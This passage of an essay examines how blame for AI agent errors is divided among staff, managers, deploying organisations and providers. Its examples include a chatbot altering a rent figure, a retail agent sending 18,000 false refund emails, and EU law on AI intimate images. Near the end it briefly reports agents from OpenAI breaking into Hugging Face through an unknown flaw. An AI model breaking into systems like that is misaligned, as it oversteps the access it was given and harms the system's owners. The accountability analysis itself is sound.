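How much blame each deserves depends on how the error happened. If the officer typed £412 instead of £214 and had six minutes to notice, most of the blame is hers. If the chatbot changed the figure and she had 36 seconds, the association and her manager are more responsible than she is. This may be why the leaders in the Wharton survey were so divided, since the user can be mainly to blame for one of an agent's mistakes and her manager for another.

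Lawmakers sometimes divide responsibility this way. Under the EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, a provider can break the law without designing its system to make such images, if they are a reasonably foreseeable result and it lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. Legal 500 therefore advises providers of image generators to review their safeguards, which their customers can't do for them.

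A case described in Entrepreneur shows how the principle can separate responsibility for a mistake from responsibility for its scale. According to a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, an employee of a large US retailer used AI to automate emails to customers. Because of an error in the instructions, the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee should answer for the faulty instructions. But the company could have prevented more than 99 per cent of the false messages by making the agent stop after 100 emails until someone had read a few. Whoever could have required that limit should answer for most of the damage.

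#### Where control gives no clear answer

The principle can reward ignorance. A manager who never asks about chatbots has little control over how her team uses them, so she would seem to have little to answer for. To avoid this, we have to count the control she should have had as well as what she did have, much as Thompson refuses to excuse negligent ignorance. But then we need to know how much she should have asked, and we can't work that out from the principle. The same problem arises with the IT executives who expect to answer for agents that other departments deployed. They share some responsibility if they could have blocked those agents, but much less if the board had told them not to get in the way.

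It also gives no formula for dividing compensation when several people could each have prevented the harm. Suppose the officer, the reviewer and the manager each had a fair chance to stop the wrong letter. Each can correctly say that the other two also failed. Thompson answers that nobody's failure excuses anyone else's, which works for criticism and discipline. But if the tenant is owed £600, three people who each bear full responsibility don't owe her £1,800 in total, and the fact that each had control doesn't imply that they should pay £200 each.

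Sometimes nobody controls the event that does the harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used a flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about. Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere warns in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* that with complex and opaque systems "proving causation and fault becomes incredibly difficult". On his panel, 69 per cent agreed that holding agents accountable requires new management approaches. A quarter disagreed, and worried that treating AI as exceptional would distract from holding people and organisations accountable.

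The minority is right about who should answer, even if managers do need new methods. Whoever chose to run an agent they couldn't predict can explain that choice and can stop running it. But this holds people accountable for deciding to take a risk, which is a looser standard than control over what happened. It would also make the housing association answerable for a chatbot fault that no reasonable test would have found. It seems fair for the association to cover the tenant's loss, since she never agreed to the risk, but it would be unfair to dismiss the head of housing over the fault.

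The tenant can't apply the principle herself, because she doesn't know who set the caseloads or wrote the prompt. She needs one party to complain to, and the association is the obvious one, as Air Canada was for Moffatt. It can compensate her first and work out afterwards what the officer, the manager and the provider each contributed. If it later lets an agent negotiate repayment plans, the agent should, under the Commission's guidelines, disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The tenant would then know the association is answerable for whatever the agent agrees to, even if the association can't tell which of its staff gave the agent its instructions.
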